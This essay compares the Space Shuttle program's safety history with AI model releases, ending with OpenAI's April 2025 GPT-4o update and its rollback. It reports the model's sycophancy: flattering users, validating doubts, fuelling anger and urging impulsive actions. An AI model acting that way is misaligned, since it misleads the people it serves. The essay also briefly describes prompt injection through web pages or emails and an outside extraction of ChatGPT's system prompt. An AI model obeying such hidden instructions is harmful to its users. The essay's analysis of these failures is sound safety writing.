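# Where the comparison between Space Shuttle operations and AI product releases breaks down

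## The 1982 declaration that the Shuttle was operational, and the lesson drawn from it

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011. A winged orbiter carried the crew and cargo, an external tank fed the orbiter's engines, and two solid-fuel boosters provided extra thrust at launch. Two orbiters were destroyed in flight, Challenger shortly after launch in January 1986 and Columbia during re-entry in February 2003. The investigators of both accidents found a mechanical cause, but they also blamed NASA for treating the Shuttle as a finished transport system. They judged that, whatever its official status, it was still a developmental vehicle, meaning one whose operators are still learning from each flight how it behaves.

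Some writers on AI safety cite this history as a warning to companies that release AI models like the ones behind ChatGPT. In both cases, an organisation under pressure over money and prestige puts a machine into public service before it understands the machine well. How far the warning applies depends on what can be learned from the Shuttle's history, and the investigators drew several lessons from it that are easy to confuse.

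### Four flights and a speech

Columbia made the first Shuttle flight on 12 April 1981 and three more over the following 15 months. The fourth ended on 4 July 1982 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where President Ronald Reagan met the crew. Reagan told the crowd that "the test flights are over" and that, from the next flight on, Columbia and her sister ships would be "fully operational, ready to provide economical and routine access to space" (Reagan Library, 1982). Operational status in this sense is the official claim that a system has finished testing and is ready for routine use.

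NASA had tested the Shuttle less than the 1982 declaration suggests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recounts that the agency ground-tested the engines, boosters, tank and orbiter separately, and certified the assembled vehicle using analytical models, without a test flight. NASA also put a crew on the first orbital flight, which it had not done with earlier spacecraft. Columbia lost 16 heat-shield tiles on that flight, and another 148 were damaged.

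The Board gives two non-engineering reasons for declaring the Shuttle operational so early. The first is that NASA wanted quick presidential approval for its next big project, a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle still counted as developmental. The second is competition from Ariane, the European Space Agency's expendable rocket, which first flew in December 1979 and by 1982 was competing with the Shuttle for contracts to launch commercial satellites. To win those contracts, NASA charged $42 million a launch, less than a third of the real cost.

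NASA also made the station argument itself. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (June 1986) quotes the NASA administrator, James Beggs, pressing for a station in September 1983: "The point that we have made is that the Shuttle is now operational." Reagan's speech at Edwards had not been the commitment to a station that NASA wanted, according to an editorial of 12 July in Aviation Week (1982).

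### What the Shuttle did next

NASA had sold the Shuttle on speed and cheapness, so its performance is easy to set beside the promise.

| | Promise | By the end of 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a returned orbiter for launch | 10 working days (projected in 1975) | 67 days on average |
| Flights a year | 50, later cut to 24 | 9, the most in any year so far |
| Cost per flight, in 1971 dollars | $7.7 million | $52.9 million |

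The planned turnaround of ten working days equals two calendar weeks, so the orbiters needed roughly five times as long as planned, not the seven times that comes from comparing working days with calendar days. NASA meant to reach 24 flights a year in 1989, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, or in 1990, according to the Rogers Commission. The Commission thought that even the 15 flights scheduled for 1986 were out of reach. The Shuttle was still useful. In November 1984, astronauts retrieved two stranded communications satellites on a mission that NASA conceived and flew within ten months, though this was an exceptional achievement rather than the routine service NASA had promised.

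On 28 January 1986, on the program's 25th mission, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven crew members. NASA did not fly again for 32 months. In 2003 it lost Columbia and another seven people. The program flew 135 missions and lost two orbiters, or one per 67.5 flights, according to *Reflections on safety*, a 2024 essay by a former spacecraft test engineer for OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The essay also includes estimates that the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, collected before the program ended. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while the engineers put it at 1 in 100.

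The Shuttle's rate of one loss in 67.5 flights is about 1.5 percent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that rockets in general fail between two and five percent of the time, so the Shuttle's record was quite respectable for a rocket. It was disastrous only for the routine way to travel that Reagan had described, and the Board doubted that any space vehicle would match commercial aviation in its readers' lifetime. Whether a system should be called "operational" therefore depends a good deal on what people expect it to resemble.

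The final loss rate also allows a rough check on how much the four test flights could have proved. If every flight carried a 1-in-67.5 risk, the chance of four safe landings in a row was about 94 percent. A far worse vehicle, one that killed its crew on one flight in ten, would still have completed four flights safely about two times in three, so four successes were little evidence that the Shuttle was the safer of the two. The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have offered much reassurance either, because a vehicle with the Shuttle's final loss rate would complete that many safely about 70 percent of the time. Real flights are not identical trials, and engineers learn much more from a flight than whether it landed, so it matters what NASA did with the rest of the information.

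### Five claims inside one lesson

"The Shuttle was never operational" is a slogan that bundles five claims. Someone could accept any of them and reject the others.

1. NASA and the White House claimed operational status before they had the evidence for it.
2. They chose the moment for reasons of budget and competition.
3. People inside the program worked differently because of the status, and past success became an excuse for anomalies.
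4. Customers and government agencies came to depend on the Shuttle.
5. No independent safety body was strong enough to contest the status or to stop a launch.

The history of the speech largely establishes the timing of the declaration and the motive for it. The changes in practice take longer to explain, and they involve one small part of the boosters.

Each booster was built from steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint kept the burning gas inside. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings, so any charring or erosion of the rubber was an anomaly, meaning behaviour the design did not predict, whether or not it caused harm. The Rogers Commission found one anomaly in these joints over the first nine flights. From the tenth flight, early in 1984, to Challenger's last, more than half of the missions had one. Nobody at NASA plotted the trend. "The data just jumps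 off the page at you," the head of quality assurance at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, later told the Commission.

One reason nobody higher up saw it was a change in reporting rules that was justified by the Shuttle's operational status. Until 1983, Marshall and the other project offices had to report all flight-critical problems and trends to the program's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. That year NASA cut the requirement down to problems with shared hardware and with the places where parts meet, which left out flight-safety problems and trends altogether. The Johnson safety director, who had submitted the change, explained in a May 1986 memo that the old rules were not productive for the operational phase of the program. His memo comes closer than any other evidence in either inquiry to showing that the status itself did damage,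 because the man responsible for the change gave the status as his reason. The Rogers Commission also found that several safety offices lost staff or were reorganised after the declaration, and inferred that the reason was a belief that routine flights need less checking. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) later cited complacency after the Shuttle became operational, but it was restating the Commission's finding and is not independent evidence.

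Reporting had been reduced, and by the mid-1980s, in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's words, managers "increasingly accepted" components that performed below specification, because earlier deviations had not spoiled earlier flights. The pace of flights made this worse. A developmental program flies in order to learn, but NASA was flying Shuttles faster than it could study the results. It held the readiness review for Challenger's last mission while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit. When that Shuttle landed, inspectors found heavy brake damage and more O-ring erosion, too late for the review, as the Rogers Commission pointed out.

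Dependence on the Shuttle grew through both policy and commerce. On the day of the speech, Reagan also made the Shuttle the primary launch system for national security and civil government missions, and by the end of 1985 NASA held 44 orders for future commercial launches. The Rogers Commission thought that the need to keep faith with customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". The pressure came from the schedule, and the Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA pushed for the Challenger launch. There were also few alternatives to the Shuttle, because when the government approved it in 1972 it decided to fund no other space transport technology. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, that decision guided policy for more than 20 years. Some of the dependence therefore existed before the 1982 declaration, which turned it into contracts and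 launch dates.

The Rogers Commission called its chapter on the safety staff who might have objected "The Silent Safety Program". NASA's chief engineer, who had overall charge of safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on Shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the quality office reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued with NASA by telephone about whether the O-rings would seal in the cold, and the Commission reported that nobody thought to invite a safety representative. Congress had created an outside panel after a fatal Apollo fire in 1967, but the panel could only advise, and the Commission found no sign that it had ever looked into the design of the booster joint.

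NASA did not make its safety organization independent after Challenger. It set up a headquarters safety office in July 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the head of that office lacked direct authority and that safety staff across the agency were still funded by the programs they were supposed to check. In 2002, a year before the Columbia accident, a task force told NASA that it had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a mission. The Board contrasted this with the US Navy's submarine programs, where the people responsible for technical requirements do not report to the manager responsible for budget and schedule, and a program manager cannot waive those requirements alone.

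### Whether the label was a cause

NASA had begun to tolerate the fatal flaw well before Reagan spoke, which is the main difficulty with blaming the declaration. In a 1977 pressure test, Thiokol found that the booster joint opened slightly under load, when it was designed to close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". A few months later, his branch warned in a memo that a hot-gas leak could be catastrophic. In November 1981, after the Shuttle's second flight, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring from one of these joints in a recovered booster. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA left the finding out of the top-level readiness review of March 1982, and Marshall did not give it a number in its problem-tracking system. All of this happened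 before the test flights ended, while the Shuttle was officially developmental and everyone was supposed to be looking for such problems.

Some people at NASA remained cautious after the declaration. In December 1982, five months after the speech, Marshall moved the joint into a more serious category, for parts that have no reliable backup and whose failure would destroy the vehicle. But much of the paperwork continued to list the joint as having a backup, and one tracking system did so until five weeks after Challenger was destroyed.

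The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known account of how this sort of acceptance works. She calls it normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat anomalies as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm. The O-rings fit the pattern closely. Each time the damage grew, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable, much of this in formal reviews. In the summer of 1985 the head of the Shuttle program at headquarters left one such review believing that a stronger leak test would reduce the erosion. By then, the Rogers Commission found, Marshall had already used the stronger test on four of the boosters' nozzle joints, and all four had eroded. A run of flights that end well is enough to produce this acceptance, even without a presidential declaration.

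The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used the same idea for its own accident. Insulating foam had been falling off the external tank and hitting the orbiter for 22 years, and managers had come to think of it as a maintenance matter. But the Board went further than Vaughan's mechanism requires and included "mischaracterizations of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" in an unranked list of organizational causes, along with budget limits, schedule pressure and compromises in the original design. It placed all of them in NASA's "history and culture", and culture is hard to test as a cause; one contributor to *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume, calls it a "slippery concept". Few independent inquiries support these explanations. *Power to Explore*, the history of the Marshall center, says that journalists and academics have mostly reused the Rogers Commission's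 evidence to confirm the Commission's own thesis. That criticism is valid, even though Marshall had a motive for making it because the Commission blamed the center.

The label seems not to have started the acceptance of damaged O-rings, but to have helped it spread. The clearest case is the reporting rule of 1983. Engineers at Marshall had already come to treat the erosion as normal, and the new rule kept the people who might have been alarmed from hearing about it. The Board's view gets some support, though, from the fact that NASA had been planning for an operational phase since the early 1970s. It had always intended its crew safety panel, for instance, to last only through design, development and flight tests, and the panel stopped functioning in 1980, before the first launch. People were arranging their work around operational status long before the speech in July 1982, so the fact that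 the erosion came first rules out the speech as the origin of the problem, but not the ambition to be operational.

### Who applies this to AI, and what they claim

*Reflections on safety* is an essay by an engineer who was working on a launch console when an uncrewed rocket exploded in front of the team, and who later moved into writing risk standards for AI. The essay identifies three failings in the Challenger disaster: managers put the schedule before safety, nobody properly understood the O-ring problem, and the safety culture was poor. It argues that developers of general-purpose AI share all three. It says they race to train the next model and evaluate the risks afterwards, and it takes the fact that their models often behave unexpectedly as proof that nobody thoroughly understands them. As a remedy, it recommends a safety culture like that of the Navy's submarine program, which the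 Columbia investigators admired. The essay does not discuss operational status or what would correspond to it in AI.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower and sharper claim in an essay titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes in a piece of the same title. Rehberger writes about companies that let a language model's output trigger real actions, although the model will not reliably follow its instructions and an attacker can hijack it. Attackers usually do this by prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so companies lower their guard or drop human oversight. They reason that "it worked last time" and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Here too, the quoted passages don't discuss operational status, and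 the mechanism Rehberger takes from Vaughan can work without a system being declared operational.

Willison's analogy has a gap that he partly admits. Vaughan was explaining a disaster that had already happened, while Willison was writing in December 2025 about a flaw with, as he put it, no headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. He wondered whether anyone would care until there was one. Until then, his comparison to Challenger is a forecast. The analogy is also loose because an O-ring had a specification that any erosion violated. No comparable document specifies in detail what a language model should write, so it is much harder to agree on what counts as an anomaly.

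So neither text argues that the Shuttle was declared operational too early, or for the claims about why it was. An AI company's closest equivalent to Reagan's speech is a general release, which opens a model to anyone with an account and so presents it as fit for everyday use.

### Why an AI release might be different

An AI model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it. A model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, rather than only answering questions, is called an agent. Companies also use their own models before the public can, which is called internal deployment, so a model may be able to do harm before its release.

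Four differences might break the comparison with the Shuttle. The first is repair. A developer can patch a released model by changing the model, its instructions or the software around it. It can also restore the earlier version (a rollback) or begin by releasing the model to a small group of users (a staged rollout). Some AI companies base a whole policy, iterative deployment, on learning from one release how to make the next one safer. NASA could patch the Shuttle's software, but it could not fix a booster in flight. The second difference is parallel use. NASA flew nine missions in its busiest year before Challenger, while a popular model serves millions of people at once. Developers can therefore gather evidence much faster than Shuttle managers could, but every copy of a model shares the same flaws, so many can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The third is the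 size of each harm. Shuttle failures were rare, catastrophic and televised, whereas a model usually fails in small ways, such as giving bad advice, and the harm adds up. The fourth is that much of the harm from models is not physical. It affects people's money, privacy, reputation or state of mind, and leaves no physical wreckage for investigators to examine.

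## The Shuttle's flight software, a part that could be patched

The Shuttle's crews depended on its flight software as much as on its steel boosters, and NASA rewrote parts of that software throughout the program. AI models seem different from the Shuttle because software is easier to repair than steel. If being easy to change makes a system safe, the Shuttle's software should show that benefit too.

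### What the programs did

Every connection between the pilot's controls and the Shuttle's wings and tail ran through computers, where older aircraft used cables and linkages. The Shuttle was unstable and needed constant correction by a pilot or an automatic system as it flew up or down through the atmosphere. The software also throttled the main engines, commanded the release of the boosters and the tank, and ran displays and payloads in orbit. By the early 1990s, according to the National Research Council, the primary software had about 400,000 lines of code. That was too much to fit in the computers' memory, so they loaded a different portion for each phase of a flight.

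Four computers ran identical copies of this software and compared results, and if one computer's results differed, the others shut it out. This protected the crew if a computer broke, but not if the program contained a mistake, because all four would make it together. Garman (1981), deputy chief of the software division at the Johnson Space Center, wrote in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that people on the project could not bear the thought of one bug turning the orbiter into "an inert mass of tiles, wires, and airframe." To guard against this, NASA decided in 1976 to put a different program in a fifth computer. IBM wrote the primary software, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, wrote the backup. Both companies worked from the same requirements and used the same compiler, the tool that translates code into machine instructions, so some mistakes could still end up in both programs.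 Copies of one AI model also share the same mistakes, and they have no such backup unless the developer keeps a different model in reserve.

NASA soon saw the failure it had feared, though only in a simulator. In September 1981 the crew of the second flight was rehearsing an emergency landing in Spain when all four primary computers froze, and the crew switched to the backup. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, traces the freeze to code that restarted before finishing its first run. The freeze happened only if the third engine failed between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second. Orr, who had tested the software, notes that the same fault was aboard the first flight.

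### Yearly releases and a last-minute patch

NASA released a new version of the flight software about once a year. Each took up to 28 months to develop, so the contractors worked on several at a time. The National Research Council lists 14 releases from 1983 to 1991, the smallest with 1,100 changed lines and the largest with 32,000. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), covering the years to 1999, put the average at about 18,000 changed lines. Some changes corrected errors, while others added functions or dealt with new hardware.

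After delivery, NASA spent another six to nine months testing the release with flight hardware and training crews on it, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). A separate contractor fitted the release to each mission, adding payload data and any late patches. A new requirement took an average of two years to go from request to use, according to Tomayko's *Computers in Spaceflight* (1988), a history written for NASA. An AI company that took this long to change its models would be far behind its competitors.

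NASA could also patch the software quickly. In August 1984, hours before a planned launch, a hardware test showed that the computers might mistime the "arm" and "fire" commands that released the boosters and the tank. Orr puts the chance of hitting the fault at 1 in 6. NASA stopped the preparations, programmers wrote a patch, and engineers took extra time to look for anything they had missed. The Shuttle flew two days late. The faulty code had also been on board in June, when the same crew's launch was aborted after the main engines lit. The August fix was much like an urgent patch to an AI product, except that NASA found and fixed the fault before the software had to send those commands in flight.

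### The fault that stopped the first launch

Earlier changes to the code caused the software's most public failure, on 10 April 1981, two days before the first flight. About 20 minutes before the scheduled launch, controllers started the backup program and found that it would not synchronise with the primary computers. They called off the launch attempt with the countdown at nine minutes, according to NASA.

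Garman explains that when engineers switched on the first computer, 30 hours before the scheduled launch, it had to set a start time for its repeating tasks so that they would line up with the data the vehicle sent to the ground. To keep all the computers in agreement, the program normally took the time from the next entry in its queue of scheduled tasks, which was always a fraction of a second ahead, rather than from a clock. It used the clock only if the queue was empty, as it should have been with only one computer running.

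About two years before the flight, programmers had switched to a shared routine that left an entry in the queue, close enough to the real time to do no harm. A year later, to prevent a possible overload elsewhere, they slightly lengthened a delay in that routine. This created a 1-in-67 chance that the first computer, when switched on, would calculate a start time that seemed to have already passed. When this happened, the computer moved nearly all its work one cycle later. A few tasks kept to the original schedule, so their data arrived one cycle too early for the backup. Its designers had made it reject mistimed data in case the primary software had failed, so it shut out two of the four groups of flight-control connections.

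Testing missed the fault for several reasons. The second change came late in the test program. Most simulations began from a saved point because starting the computers from scratch was expensive. To reveal the fault, a simulation also needed either a realistic model of the data stream or both programs running together. Even under those conditions, testers would have needed about 46 fresh starts for an even chance of seeing the problem once. One laboratory apparently saw it four months before the flight. Garman describes the temptation to suspect the laboratory's equipment when a fault doesn't recur on a second try.

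By early afternoon on the day of the failed launch, experts working together in one room had understood most of the fault. They could not restart the computers straight away because the computers were helping to manage a fully fuelled vehicle. A restart that night cleared the problem, and NASA launched on Sunday 12 April without a full explanation. An IBM analyst completed the explanation about eight hours after lift-off.

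Nobody could fully explain the anomaly, but unlike with the O-rings, NASA had a way to check for it before launch. Engineers could confirm on the pad that the timing was right, and they knew it would then stay right for the whole flight. They had no such check for whether an O-ring would seal. Garman did not consider the bug dangerous in flight, but he worried that it had come from changes to the software. Software is the easiest part of a system to change, he wrote, "but in change, it is the easiest to compromise". One of the two changes that led to the scrub was itself a fix.

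### Who checked the code, and how strictly

IBM kept its verifiers separate from its programmers, under different managers. According to Tomayko, there were a little less than half as many verifiers as developers, and they used 35 percent of the software budget. They assumed that nobody had tested the code they received. For the first flight they put it through 1,020 tests, with the expected results written down in advance, including what should appear on the crew's screens. But their computer time was limited. Orr remembers a test that needed 18 hours on a computer he could use for only three hours each weekend, so a single run took six or seven weeks.

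Richard Feynman examined this system for the Rogers Commission, which printed his findings, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, as Appendix F of its report. He wanted to know whether the failings behind the O-rings were limited to the boosters, and he found that standards had slipped for the main engines too. The original rule allowed a part to run for a given time only if two samples had lasted twice as long without failing. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, although half that figure would have kept the old margin. NASA also argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. Officials reasoned similarly about the boosters. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, but because erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, officials claimed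 a "safety factor of three".

Feynman saw no sign that people in the software group were "gradually fooling" themselves while standards dropped. The verifiers behaved like a sceptical customer, and an error found in their tests caused real concern and a study of its origin. But he also reported that managers had recently suggested cutting the tests, which they considered unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history. He objected that a small change in one part of a program can cause errors in another, as had happened in 1981. He argued that if NASA wanted to save money, it should request fewer changes and test each one as thoroughly as before.

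He did not praise the hardware that supplied data to the computers. Some temperature sensors had begun to fail, and NASA was still using them 18 months later, when two failed at the same time and stopped a launch. NASA then used one of these unreliable sensors again on a later flight. The 1982 declaration applied to sensors, engines and software alike, so it cannot by itself explain why one group kept its standards and others did not.

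Within a few years, NASA was again looking to save money on checks. IBM both wrote the code and employed the people who verified it, and after Challenger an expert committee questioned their independence. In 1988 NASA hired Intermetrics, the firm that had written the compiler, to do a further check from outside. By the early 1990s this cost $3.2 million a year, about 3 percent of what NASA spent on the flight software. The Shuttle office planned to end it by October 1992 because it considered the software and the process behind it "sufficiently mature". But the two latest releases had together changed 60,000 lines, equal to about 15 percent of the primary program. The National Research Council gave this constant change as a main reason to keep the outside check, and NASA kept it. However, Intermetrics still reported only to the Shuttle office.

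### What the error counts measure

*They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996), a magazine article that made the software group widely known, calls the program "bug-free". Other published error counts range from six to thousands, mostly because people counted different things.

| Source | Count | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| Orr | 2,764 | Reports confirmed as errors before the first flight |
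| Tomayko | Over 200 pages | Known exceptions and their descriptions, June 1983 |
| Feynman | About 6 | Unexpected errors found in verification tests, up to 1986 |
| Orr | Over 300 | Errors present when Challenger was lost, found over the next 25 years |
| Fishman | 17 | Errors in the 11 latest versions, as of 1996 |

Feynman's count of six errors and Orr's count of 300 both cover the software of 1986. Feynman could count only what the verifiers had found by then, while Orr had 25 more years of discoveries to draw on. Fishman does not say at what stage his 17 errors were found, but he reports that the group caught 99.9 percent of errors before delivery, so these are probably the ones that got through. He gives no source for his claim that a comparable commercial program would have 5,000. His picture of a settled office also needs some correction, since *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics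 Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, a presentation on the project's record, dates the project's worst morale and staffing problems to 1993–1998.

Some of the 300 errors could have killed a crew. One, which IBM found six weeks after the Challenger accident, had been in the software on nearly every flight. In a rare combination of engine failures, it would have cut off fuel to the steering jets, and the backup program could not have restored the flow.

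Still, software never destroyed a Shuttle, and by 1996 no crew had needed the backup in flight. Orr cites later NASA estimates that the chance of losing the crew to a software error during ascent was 1 in 600 on the first flight, compared with 1 in 12 for all causes. Near the end of the program, the figures were 1 in 4,400 and 1 in 90. Both risks fell by a factor of about seven, so software's share of the total stayed at about 2 percent. If these estimates are right, the software, which NASA could rewrite every year, became safer at roughly the same pace as the vehicle as a whole. The estimates come from a model that Orr's own analysis contributed to, and they are only a rough guide.

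Changing the software let NASA remove errors but also introduced new ones, so the ability to change it is not what made it reliable. The reliability may have come from a group that kept testing the software as if it were unproven, but the Shuttle's history is not enough to establish that, because the group was also well funded and could run the program repeatedly on the kind of computer that flew it. Firing the boosters that often would have been too expensive.

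### Specified and learned behaviour

The group also had a routine for each error, which the National Research Council described in 1996. The programmers removed the fault, identified its cause, fixed whatever had let it through earlier checks, and searched for others like it. Fishman gives an example from training software, in which a rounding error stopped the Shuttle's robot arm. The group searched the code and found eight similar cases. Seven were harmless, but the eighth could have interrupted communication with the ground.

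All of this depended on knowing exactly what the program should do. In 1996 its specification filled 40,000 pages. A change to allow satellite navigation involved 6,366 lines of code and 2,500 pages of specification.

A language model can't be checked and corrected the way the Shuttle's flight software was. Its developer trains it by adjusting the weights until the output resembles examples or scores well, and its behaviour comes from very many weights acting together. The developer can write general rules for how the model should act, but can't list the right response to every request, and many requests have no single right response. Testers can still assume that the model is unproven and try hard to break it, but they usually lack an expected result to compare with the answer. They also can't search the weights for similar mistakes, as programmers can search code. More training may correct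 one habit and disturb another. Feynman had the same worry about small changes to software, but the effects are harder to trace in a model.

The Shuttle's specification ran to 40,000 pages, but it was not fully reliable. NASA and its contractors changed the requirements more than 2,000 times between 1975 and the first flight, and Tomayko found that they were still revising them in the 1980s to match what the software actually did. Garman complained that academic methods assumed people know what they want at the start of a project, which in his experience was almost never true. In 1984, only a test on real hardware showed that the command timing was dangerous.

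AI products also contain ordinary software that isn't learned, such as the code that controls which files an agent may open or whether it needs a person's approval before sending an email. A developer can specify that code in advance and have a separate team test it much as IBM did.

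## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, withdrawn within days

OpenAI argues for releasing models before anyone fully understands them, and if it is right, much of the Shuttle comparison fails. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two ways in which AI might reach human level. In the first, a system would leap suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, and developers could prepare only by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. In the second, progress would be continuous, and developers would learn from people's use of the current system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI used to expect the first and now expects the second. It concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety", and it has adopted iterative deployment as a principle.

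The Columbia investigators faulted NASA for flying a developmental vehicle as though it were finished. A company that practises iterative deployment admits that it is still learning, and releases the model partly to learn more. NASA's four test flights were also meant for learning, but each carried two astronauts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by the end of April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

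The argument depends on consecutive systems being very similar. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may limit some future models to trusted users or controlled settings.

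Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) describes a different objection, which Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made in March 2025. It concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but at first withheld for fear of misuse. The company gave a few news outlets a limited demonstration, then released a partial version, and released the full model some months later. OpenAI now attributes this caution to its old belief in a sudden leap. Brundage, who took part in the release discussions, replied that none of the caution rested on that belief. He considered the release an early case of iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one.

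Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. To him, the post seemed to treat concerns as alarmist, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and otherwise "just keep shipping". Even if the misuse OpenAI feared from GPT-2 never happened, that does not show its caution was excessive, just as a safe shuttle landing did not show that the O-rings were sound. But a developer can answer that a release needs less proof if it is easy to undo. Seven weeks later, OpenAI had to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

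### From rollout to rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing a new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells people what they want to hear. OpenAI found that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged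 people towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Altman wrote that day that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Someone outside the company extracted the old and new wording, and Willison compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison first thought the old line had caused the problem, but added a correction after OpenAI said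 it had not. The fault was in the newly trained weights, and the new instructions only reduced its effects.

On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On Tuesday afternoon Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and would probably be complete for paying users later that day, Fortune reported.

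The episode lasted about five days, from the first rollout to the end of the rollback, while NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months after Challenger. NASA spent that time redesigning the booster joint, and it had no earlier sound design to go back to. OpenAI restored an existing version of its model and left the repair for later.

The version OpenAI restored was also flawed. OpenAI described its answers as "more balanced", but Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered it too. Staff called this late-March version GG and the April one HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst of the flattery within days, but the milder flattery remained until August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate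 whatever users told it.

### A fault made of improvements

The April update was a patch to an existing model. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and over the following year OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The Shuttle's booster joint had been flawed from the beginning, whereas OpenAI introduced a serious fault while trying to improve a product that already worked.

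For an update of this kind, OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned from a large body of text. It trains that model on examples of ideal answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

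OpenAI tests many small changes to this process separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

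Changes that look harmless one at a time can do this in combination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while the signal from user ratings gives them 5 and 9. If user ratings make up 20 percent of the total score, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. Raising their share to 30 percent leaves the frank answer just ahead, at 7.1 to 6.9. A second increase of the same size puts the flattering answer ahead, at 7.2 to 6.8, and training then favours flattery. In a test of either change alone, the frank answer would still have won.

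The fault that stopped the first Shuttle launch in 1981 also came from a combination of two changes, made a year apart, but programmers could trace it through the code until they had fully explained it. OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that each of its changes "may have played a part". For example, it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that the training gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

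### The checks it passed

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Staff narrowed many candidate versions to a few that had scored well on intelligence and safety, and one of these, HH, then did best among users. OpenAI's own account of its checks lets readers see why each one missed the flattery.

| Check | What it covered | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared test sets | Results looked good, but the tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
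| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Flattery of ordinary users was not a reason to block a launch |
| Expert testing | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk with it at length | Some testers felt that it was slightly off, but managers went with the numbers |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small share of users | Those users liked the new version |

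OpenAI also tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has people attack the model, but it does this only for potentially frontier models and risky new kinds of product. An update that changes a model's personality would probably not get these tests.

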